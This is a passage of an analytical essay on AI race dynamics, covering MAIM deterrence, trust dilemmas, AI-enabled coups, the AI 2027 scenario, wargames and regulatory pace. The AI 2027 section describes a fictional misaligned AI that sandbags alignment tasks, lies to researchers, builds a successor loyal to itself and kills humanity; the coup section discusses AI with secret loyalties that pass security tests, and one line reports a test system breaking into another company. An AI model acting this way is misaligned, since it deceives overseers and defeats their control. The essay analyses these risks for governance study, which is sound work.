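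In their scheme, a rival starts by spying on the project. It might then get insiders to tamper with the model, or hackers to quietly sabotage its training, so that the finished AI is disappointing and nobody is sure why. If that isn't enough, the rival can openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply, bomb the data center, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The leader would find it hard to protect itself. An underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

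If every state expects this response, none should try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position but need to keep it stable. They recommend that governments make clear the order in which they would escalate, agree not to fortify their data centers, and build them far from cities. Inspections would help rivals avoid attacking a data center that only runs consumer services. If the scheme worked, nobody would get a decisive lead, and the world would stay multipolar because each power could cripple the others' AI.

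In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Mazarr doubts that anyone would believe MAIM's threat. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to strike, because its intelligence would be unreliable and no obvious threshold separates acceptable AI from dangerous AI. Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the Cold War logic of mutual assured destruction, which was stable because neither side could gain by attacking first. MAIM requires both sides to be ready to attack first.

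The best answer to Mazarr's objection about nuclear weapons is that quiet sabotage would be less likely than bombing to start a war. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between countries that are good at hacking. AI may also help a well-protected project find and fix its weaknesses, and if sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to be temporary anyway, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centers unnecessary. They still think it deserves study, since even a temporary delay would allow more work on safety.

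Rivals might instead do nothing. Rendall and colleagues note that many leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they think clear signs of an intelligence explosion could change this, and recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Much of this disagreement is about pace and continuity. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would justify an attack. If a software intelligence explosion took eight weeks instead, a rival might need longer than that to notice it, confirm it and decide what to do. MAIM works best between these extremes, when the danger is easy to recognize but still many months away. This makes it less dependable than Hendrycks and colleagues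 suggest. Yet a structural danger remains even if MAIM fails to deter the leader, because the threat can still lead to war.

### The trap in trying to get ahead

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the risk of attack is a reason not to seek a decisive lead at all. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this. States that understand this will also see a rival's project as a threat to their survival.

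Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a leader to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realize what is at stake, but then there would be no need to race them. The leader might keep its project secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or its rivals might hold back because they think they can still win, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no time for safety. So a lead long enough to allow safety work is also long enough to provoke an attack. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to destroy it.

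This objection is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, though it assumes that a government either fully understands superintelligence or doesn't understand it at all. A government might understand enough to fund its own research but not enough to risk a nuclear war. The leader might then have several safe months, but it would be gambling that the other government learns slowly, while the leader's own progress gave that government much to learn from.

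Katzke and Futerman also deny that states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is best whatever the other side does. They call the situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their example, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability p that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so the state should hold back if

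10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9.

It needs only about 11% confidence in its rival, and even unreliable inspections might provide that.

The result depends on winning being worth very little. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need 50% confidence. Before adding any gains from cooperation, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each state 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is never better than racing, even against a rival that is certain to hold back. All these numbers are illustrations, but they show that a government will stop only if it believes winning the race would be much worse than nobody racing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly suggests that adding risks such as misalignment to a race model could create the conditions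 for cooperation.

### Power in a few hands

Winning the AI race could end democracy in the United States, even if the country avoids war and keeps control of its AI. Whoever controls AI that could defeat China's army could probably defeat the US government too. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of such a project would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. This risk weakens a common argument for racing, that a US victory would protect democracy.

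The most detailed account of how this might happen is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed help from many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI could remove this check if a head of state replaced these people with systems loyal only to him or her.

The coup could also come from inside an AI company. Its leaders might give their AI systems a *secret loyalty*. Military robots, for example, could then pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Systems with a secret loyalty could also pass it on if they helped build the next generation of AI. Or a few senior people might keep the best AI for themselves and use its superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them.

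A decisive lead makes exclusive access far more dangerous, because nobody outside the project has comparable AI to help them notice or resist a plot. It also makes secret loyalties harder to find, since independent auditors would have to examine a system much more capable than their own. But a president could assemble a loyal AI workforce without such a lead by buying it from several competing companies, so having more developers gives only partial protection.

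Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, check it for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. These precautions are sensible, but they would often limit the power of the people who would have to adopt them. Nobody has yet tried a coup like this, so the case rests on what very capable AI would make possible, and we can learn little from it about how likely anyone is to try.

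Solving intent alignment wouldn't prevent a coup and might make one easier, because an AI that does what its developers intend would help them carry it out. Katzke and Futerman compare this to why we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and argue that superintelligent AI would have to put some moral or constitutional principles above its instructions. Working out those principles takes time and public debate, and a secret race allows little of either.

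### Would the race stay won?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that the first country to build AGI would win permanently. They list five kinds of catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, a preventive war, a collapse caused by many smaller shocks, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. Alignment directly addresses only the takeover. Any of the five could happen long after the first AGI. A country might align one generation of AI and fail with the next, or avoid misuse for years until someone less scrupulous took charge.

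Suppose each new generation of AI carries a 3% risk of catastrophe. Over ten generations, the total risk is about 26%. A leader that used up its lead on the first generation would face the remaining nine with rivals close behind. A singleton, whose lead is permanent, could take its time with every generation, so this argument counts only against relying on a temporary lead.

The possibility that the winner might gain complete control of the world and then lose it to its own AI is a weaker argument against calling the contest winner-take-all. The other countries would gain nothing if that happened, so it doesn't make losing the contest any more attractive.

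Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a better reason to doubt that the contest would end. Domination may require AI many levels better than a rival's, and being one level ahead may achieve little, especially if robots and weapons are slow to build. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes competition between the United States and China as a marathon with no clear finish line, in which each country tries to spread AI through its economy. If this is right, the race account is less frightening, because coming second at any point would be less disastrous. But the long competition to automate, which the displacement account depends on, would continue.

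A singleton would end that competition without necessarily ending displacement. Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons people might be unable to take power back from AI. An army that gave up its AI would lose to one that hadn't, and a society that switched off the AI running its economy would lose its livelihood. A singleton would remove the military reason but not the economic one. Its officials might still hand decisions to AI because it makes them better and faster, until they no longer understood the government they were supposed to run. With no rival, they could hand over decisions more slowly, but they might see no reason to.

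### One project or several

Some people advocate a single project to build AGI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one like the Manhattan Project. Others have proposed an international project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

The best reason for having one project is that it can stop without anyone else's agreement. Suppose AI reaches a dangerous level, and each developer has a 90% chance of recognizing this and stopping. If five developers decide independently, the chance that all of them stop is about 59%. Rendall and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse, since the least cautious developer determines the result.

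That argument applies to a single project in the whole world. If the United States merged its companies into a national project, it would end the race between them but not the race with China. It might even make the race with China worse by showing China clearly what the United States was trying to do. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that China could see the project's site by satellite and attack it. Katzke and Futerman add that putting everything in one place for better security makes a single attack more effective.

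AI Futures' *AI 2040* proposes nearly the opposite of a monopoly. The world would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries would also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", which is similar to MAIM. The best reason for keeping several projects is that nobody has to trust a single group. If one developer's leaders tried to seize power, others would have AI good enough to detect it and fight back. Rivals would also have less reason to attack, because nobody would be about to leave them behind.

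Whether it is safer to have one leading developer or many depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If it is so hard that almost any careless developer could destroy the world, having dozens of developers is extremely dangerous unless something reliably restrains them all. If alignment is fairly easy, the greater worry is the people who control the AI, and it is better to have several groups that can check one another. A small number of projects that could inspect one another and had agreed when to stop would avoid the worst of both dangers, but this requires the kind of cooperation that a decisive lead was supposed to make unnecessary.

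People who favor several projects also disagree about whether the projects' computing power should be easy to destroy. MAIM depends on vulnerable data centers. Mazarr would instead hide, disperse and harden them, and have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, because it traces much of the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Hardening makes a surprise attack less tempting, but it also makes it harder for others to shut down a project that is about to lose control of its AI.

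RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy of 2026 recommends that the United States put off choosing. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, it compares seven possible strategies, which include American dominance, building superintelligence jointly with China, a verified global halt, and relying on markets. In the bleakest, the country builds self-sufficient settlements so that some people can survive after everything else has failed. The choice among them depends on five unknowns:

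- how soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can live together stably
- whether countries can agree to restrain development
- whether one actor can gain a decisive advantage
- whether a government can suppress AI programs at home or abroad

In the meantime, RAND wants the government to fund measures that would help under many of these strategies, such as safety research, tools for verifying agreements, better information about what AI projects are doing, and emergency plans. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current US policy mostly resembles the strategy of relying on markets, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts or brakes.

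Keeping options open is a reasonable response to so much uncertainty, and tools for checking compliance with agreements would be useful to a monopolist's rivals as well as to evenly matched competitors. But the government could lose those options by waiting. If a company pulled far ahead within a few months, before the government had decided, the country would have a single project anyway, run by that company's managers.

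### Is a fear of concentrated power still coordination-centered?

Someone who used to worry about races between developers may start to worry about dictators instead, and see this as the same view applied to a new situation. That reading has some merit, because a coup carried out with perfectly obedient AI is not an alignment failure, and cooperation could often prevent it. Engineers, officials, legislators and other countries might all want to stop one group from getting exclusive access to the best AI, while each hesitates to be the first to object. Rivalry with other countries also makes objecting look disloyal and gives the project an excuse for secrecy.

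Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, a risk is structural if better behavior by any one agent would not have made the harm much less likely. A coup would therefore count as misuse if it would not have happened had the would-be dictator behaved better. But if almost anyone in the same position would have been tempted and able to take power, the risk would be structural, because replacing the leader would change little.

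A fear of concentrated power is coordination-centered when it concerns how a few people came to hold so much power and why nobody stopped them, but much less so when it concerns what they do afterwards. Once one group has secure control, competition no longer explains its choices, and the future depends on what its members want and whether their AI obeys them. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes after that point has moved away from a coordination-centered view.

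## What do scenario exercises show about a two-sided race during fast takeoff?

No takeoff has happened yet, so some forecasters write one out month by month, and others have people act one out. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known written scenario, in which an American company and a Chinese one race toward superintelligence. Formal race models reduce each side to a few numbers, whereas a scenario has to include who makes each decision and what they know at the time.

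### The race up to October 2027

OpenBrain is the fictional leading American AI developer, and China gathers its AI research around a company called DeepCent. At the end of 2025, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research because it wants to beat both China and its American rivals.

The scenario measures the benefit with a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI methods improve with AI's help than without it. With a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain makes ten months of progress on methods in one month. Overall progress speeds up by only about (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5 times, because the half of it that comes from computing power doesn't accelerate.

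In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and is losing ground. In February 2027, its spies use an insider's login to steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, in under two hours. They copy its *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has cut its main data center off from outside networks.

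| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.5 | Six months behind |
| January 2027 | 3 | Steals Agent-2 the next month |
| March 2027 | 4 | Adapting Agent-2 to its own chips |
| June 2027 | 10 | Still receiving secrets from a spy |
| August 2027 | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | 50 | Two months behind |
| November 2027, race ending | Not stated | Three months behind |
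| December 2027, slowdown ending | At least 20 | Level |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | 200 | Close behind, with a multiplier of 150 |

The August figures are consistent with each other, since DeepCent's multiplier of 10 is what OpenBrain had two months earlier. At a multiplier of 50, methods improve as much in two months as they would in more than eight years at the old pace. That is far less than Kokotajlo's 30-year yardstick, but American officials in the story already wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenseless.

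By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and about 50 times as fast. Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and outside a few checkable areas it couldn't distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 intends to design its successor to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain.

The safety team finds signs of this but no proof. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that monitor its internal activity also flag thoughts about deception and takeover, but these tools often give false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to an older model. In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government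 sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Those who want to keep using Agent-4 tell the committee that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

### Two votes, two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. China offers large concessions for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop while they are winning, and the race continues.

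Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most of the government. In 2028 the leading AI in each country tells its generals that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries let AI run new factories and parts of their armed forces. The two AIs then negotiate a peace under which both countries replace them with Consensus-1, a successor the AIs design together. It serves the two AIs, though the humans think it serves both nations. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

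In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they can no longer agree on a cover story. Researchers question them separately and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1's multiplier is only 20, compared with Agent-4's 70, and OpenBrain loses its lead.

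The president restores OpenBrain's lead by merging the five next-largest American projects into it, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain has an aligned model by January 2028 and superintelligence by April. DeepCent's AI is misaligned and secretly betrays China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Humanity survives under a world government that the United States controls. The Oversight Committee, by then 10 to 20 people, either gives up its power over the AI or keeps it indefinitely. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider both outcomes plausible.

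### Taking the rivals away

Removing the rivals from the story helps to show how much of the disaster comes from competition.

| What happens | What rivalry contributes | Likely result without any rival |
|---|---|---|
| Training makes Agent-4 misaligned | Less patience for safety work | Probably the same |
| OpenBrain puts off security that would slow research | Pressure to stay ahead | Better security, and less need for it |
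| OpenBrain releases a smaller model that testers consider extremely dangerous | American competitors are catching up | It can wait |
| The committee keeps using Agent-4 | DeepCent is two months behind | It probably pauses |
| The president rejects a treaty | A chance to defeat China | There is nobody to sign one with |
| Generals let AI run weapons | Fear of the other side's weapons | Little reason to do it |

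Misaligned AI would almost certainly still appear. Kokotajlo and colleagues give two reasons: the people and AI systems overseeing training can't reliably tell success from failure, and decision-makers won't give up much performance for safety. A rival makes the second problem worse but has little to do with the first.

The vote depends much more on China. It would have gone the other way if two of the six members in the majority had switched sides, and DeepCent's progress was the best argument those six had heard for voting as they did. OpenBrain's American competitors are about six months behind, since the models they release in July are nearly as good as OpenBrain's coding AI from January. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has an aligned model about three months after the vote. Without DeepCent, it could have stopped for those three months and still been in the lead.

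That calculation depends on alignment being solvable in three months, and Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves call the slowdown ending's technical assumptions optimistic. They also think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case there would have been nothing to vote on. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Agent-4 has a 90% chance of being misaligned and researchers have a 50% chance of noticing. If they notice, the committee continues anyway 60% of the time with a rival and 20% of the time without one. If continuing with a misaligned Agent-4 always ends in catastrophe and pausing always prevents it, the risk is

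0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 72% with a rival, and

0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 54% without one.

Removing the rival, DeepCent, eliminates a quarter of the risk. Reliable alignment and perfect cooperation would each eliminate all of it, though perfect cooperation is a much bigger change than removing DeepCent. In the scenario, the catastrophe therefore comes from failures of both alignment and coordination. Misalignment creates the danger, and rivalry makes people less willing to stop once they have seen signs of it.

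What happens in China in the slowdown ending is the best example of competition causing misalignment. The Chinese government suspects that its AI has the same problem as Agent-4, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It chooses an alignment method that is supposed to barely reduce performance, and the method fails.

The two countries don't agree to slow down in either ending. In the race ending, the United States refuses because it is ahead. In the slowdown ending, the two sides are level by December 2027, but neither wants to look weak or trusts the technology for checking compliance. Humanity survives in that ending because one side slowed down alone and had enough computing power to recover. The scenario is therefore awkward to cite as an argument for international cooperation, although Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend the course it describes.

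Displacement also matters little before the decisive vote. By October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. In the race ending, people probably lose their last chance to stay in control in December 2027, a year before the new factories are making a million robots a month. So *AI 2027* illustrates how the race account could work in a fast takeoff, but most of the displacement happens too late to affect the outcome.

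### A slower takeoff by agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), from the same group, describes how it would like governments to delay superintelligence until 2040. In AI Futures' story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted together. Several companies in several countries would continue to improve AI under a slowdown that each side could verify. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*, as wanting development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

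Plan A complicates the question of whether coordination-centered views depend on a gradual takeoff, because in Plan A the pace depends on whether governments cooperate, not just on the technology. Someone can therefore expect a fast takeoff *by default* and still think coordination matters most, because coordination would make it gradual.

A slower takeoff could still lead to gradual disempowerment. In Plan A, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, even with negotiated limits on AI and robots. Benjamin Todd guessed that gradual disempowerment would take five to ten years, so an agreement that ended the race could leave enough time for it to happen, unlike the faster takeoff in *AI 2027*. The plan includes a "Citizen's Dividend" that makes ordinary people much richer, but they can still lose political power if the state no longer needs their work.

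Plan A is also not evidence that governments would cooperate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list, and AI Futures claims only that it is plausible enough to aim for. One reader objected that it assumes that by 2028 political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the race with China, and thought the US government would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands while negotiating with China. The criticism is reasonable, especially since the government in *AI 2027* does something similar.

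There is at least some real demand for an agreement. After a system OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies wanted government-backed rules that would apply to all of them at once. The experts it cites say no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals might overtake it. OpenBrain's leaders use nearly the same argument to justify keeping Agent-4 running.

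### Acting the race out

In a tabletop exercise, several people play the decision-makers, so no single author controls what happens. The longest-running one on AI races is Intelligence Rising, in which players represent states and AI developers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. They repeatedly saw races destabilize the situation, and found that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe and that company and national interests were hard to reconcile. These patterns are more informative than a single story, but they are the impressions of organizers who also designed the rules that reward or punish racing.

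The AI Futures Project runs its own four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 players. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run it more than 30 times, with players including AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The game begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen it.

Most games end with superintelligence, which may or may not follow human intentions. Cyberattacks happen in every game. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. In some games, governments barely react and the leading company ends up with the power.

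The games end in different ways even though they all start from the same position, which suggests that a fast two-sided race doesn't have one inevitable result. But the games aren't evidence that the starting position is realistic. They also aren't independent of *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo and colleagues used about 25 earlier exercises to develop the scenario and then used it to set up the games. It isn't surprising that players who start with a stolen model and superhuman programmers nearly always see cyberattacks and usually see superintelligence.

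Exercises for officials tend to examine one government's response to a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which players act as senior US national security officials and recommend a response to the president. These runs can show how US officials would deliberate, but no opposing team reacts to their decisions.

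RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the first round, criminals misuse a government-backed model called FlowGPT. The second round adds an equally capable rival model that anyone can download and that has few safety limits, so the government loses its leverage. Changing one feature between rounds makes the rival's effect easier to see. However, the designers decided in advance that the rival would remove the government's leverage, so the sessions can show how officials respond to that loss but not how likely it is.

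### How much these exercises can prove

A scenario follows one path its writers chose, and a detailed path is less likely than it feels. If a story has ten turning points and each has an 80% chance of going as written, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of coming true. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that they describe one of many possible futures. They argue that vague claims about the future are hard to check, and that working out every step made them notice problems they would otherwise have missed. Those are good reasons to write scenarios, but they don't justify treating a plot as evidence about probabilities.

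The scenario's pace is one of its least certain parts. AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. A five-year version would be a very different story, because the committee could spend months investigating Agent-4 and at least one more presidential election would take place. So far, measurable AI progress has been somewhat slower than the scenario predicted.

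The Centre for Future Generations wrote five scenarios with two endings each. It sorts them by whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and by whether one actor dominates or several compete. This makes it easier to see which conclusions depend on speed and which on the number of competitors. However, the ten endings aren't independent evidence, because they could all share the same mistaken assumption.

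*AI 2027* also simplifies the field to two serious contenders, which looked doubtful by early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore describes a four-way race, in which two more American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain. Close American rivals would make it harder for OpenBrain to pause voluntarily, because it would lose its lead in one month instead of two. But the US government could order all three American companies to stop at once, which it can't do to DeepCent. Adding American companies therefore makes the race more intense but not necessarily harder to control, while adding another country would probably make it both.

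In tabletop games, organizers also choose and brief the players. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes an adaptation of the *AI 2027* exercise for people concerned with animal welfare. The organizers chose participants for their potential influence on the animal movement, gave them roles that matched their expertise, and asked them to stay in character. They first ran the original exercise unchanged and then wrote a new opening about animals. This is a sensible way to prepare a group for decisions it might face, but it shows how much the briefing determines what players think about. If organizers tell someone to play a hawkish president, the resulting arms race is weak evidence that a real president would start one.

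Organizers could learn more by running the same game many times, assigning players at random, and changing only how far DeepCent trails OpenBrain. If committees paused in 15 of 20 games when DeepCent was twelve months behind but in only 5 of 20 when it was two months behind, that would be fairly good evidence that a close rival makes those players less likely to pause. Real officials might still behave differently with their careers and countries at stake.

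Vivid stories about a race may also encourage people to race. After reading *AI 2027*, an American official and a Chinese official could both reasonably conclude that they should hurry. The American might remember that a two-month lead could decide who controls the world, and that in the better ending America merges its companies and wins. The Chinese official would read that American AI helps to overthrow the Chinese government in 2030.

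Kokotajlo and colleagues say that neither ending is a recommendation and that slowing down was the better choice. They also followed the scenario with a detailed plan for ending the race. Still, a reader can easily remember the plot and forget the disclaimers, which are mostly in appendices. The story could also discourage racing, because the side that wins the race in the first ending is dead by 2030. Researchers could test the scenario's effect by asking officials, before and after they read it, whether they would support a verified slowdown.

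## Can institutions decide as fast as AI changes?

In *AI 2027*, an Oversight Committee has only weeks to decide whether to keep using a suspicious AI. Real governments usually take much longer. Officials have to notice a problem, agree on what it is, decide what to do, and get people to comply. As a made-up example, suppose these steps take 3, 6, 9 and 6 months, or two years in total. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for five full cycles, while a one-year takeoff would end before officials made their first decision.

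The number of cycles matters because governments rarely get a new kind of rule right the first time. With five cycles, they can pass a bad rule, watch it fail and replace it. The number of actors matters too, because reaching an agreement takes as long as the slowest party needs to decide. If one government can accept a pause within a month but its rival needs a year, the agreement will take a year.

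Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the *pacing problem*. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes an example in which governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that better AI comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, and California's law SB 53 both set a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for training. But most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 needed less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A threshold meant to cover the most capable models would therefore miss many of them.

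Acting earlier isn't an easy solution. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that a new technology is easy to change while nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. This problem, known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, also applies to technologies that develop slowly, but a fast takeoff shortens the period when people know enough to act and still can.

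### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the amount of thinking AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small part of the work, but its effect suddenly becomes large as AI's share rises.

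Suppose people do 100 units of research a year and AI does 1. If human research grows by 4% a year and AI research grows tenfold, total research effort rises by about 13% in the first year, 83% in the second and more than 400% in the third. Progress would rise less than effort, because some research has to wait for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development.

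To show what this would mean for decisions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. Scientists discover nuclear fission about 200 days before the first atomic test. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Many of Kennedy's advisers favored an air strike on the first day, and they took most of a week to settle on a naval blockade.

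Faster technological change causes trouble because people don't speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has to announce a meeting of its advisers at least 15 days in advance, a rule that may have delayed the first COVID vaccine.

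This is a good argument about the decisions that matter most, but it may exaggerate how many there would be. Most twentieth-century inventions needed no treaty or emergency meeting, and governments could safely regulate many of them years late. But governments would still have to recognize the few that needed a quick response, while many more things than usual competed for their attention.

### Five years in Brussels, 19 days in Washington

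The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Its obligations for general-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, took effect a year later, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026, five years and three months after it proposed the law. The Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

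Some of that time was useful. The Commission's first draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators wrote most of them after ChatGPT appeared. A quicker law might have left out the technology that now matters most. Companies and regulators also had time to prepare. But the long negotiations gave opponents more opportunities to weaken the law. Chatham House, a London policy institute, reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied for weaker requirements for general-purpose models.

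The US government acted far more quickly in June 2026. At the start of the month, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again 19 days later, on July 1.

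The department could move this fast because it already had the legal power. Export-control law lets it tell a single company that it needs a license, without a vote in Congress or a public consultation. It also had to deal with only one U.S. company, whose customers used the models through servers the company controlled. Nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

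The government skipped most of the work that would have let its decision serve as a rule. A public process would have given other developers criteria to follow and Anthropic's customers a chance to object. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice, despite the order's wording to the contrary. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, developers can do little to avoid an intervention because they may not know what would trigger one.

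A mistake that lasts 19 days does fairly little harm, which is a reason to act quickly when a decision is easy to reverse. But withdrawing a model from customers doesn't by itself stop the developer from using it for research, so an intelligence explosion could continue inside a company that wasn't selling anything dangerous.

The table shows how much AI progress would occur during each of these processes if AI advanced two or ten times as fast, measured by how long that progress would have taken at the old pace. The twofold speedup is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026.

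| Process | Length | Progress at 2x | Progress at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers | 5.3 years | 10.5 years | 53 years |
| A typical two-year process | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |
| US access to a model before release | 30 days | 2 months | 10 months |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | 19 days | 5 weeks | 6 months |
| Notice of an FDA advisory meeting | 15 days | 1 month | 5 months |

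If AI progressed at ten times the old pace, it would change as much during the making of one European law as it used to in 50 years. Even a two-year process would span 20 years of change at the old pace, so the law would cover systems that no longer mattered. If the pace only doubled, keeping up with a two-year process would be hard but possible, especially if the law let regulators update the details themselves.

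A single average can also hide sudden changes in what a government most wants to know. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier (cited in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2026). An official who studied the company in March and published the findings in August would have greatly understated how much of this work AI was doing.

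### Deciding before the emergency

Institutions can save time by doing some steps in advance, as the exchange did with the automatic pause that stopped the 2010 Flash Crash. Some AI companies have tried something similar with safety thresholds, writing down which dangerous abilities they will test for and which safeguards they will add before going further if a model has those abilities.

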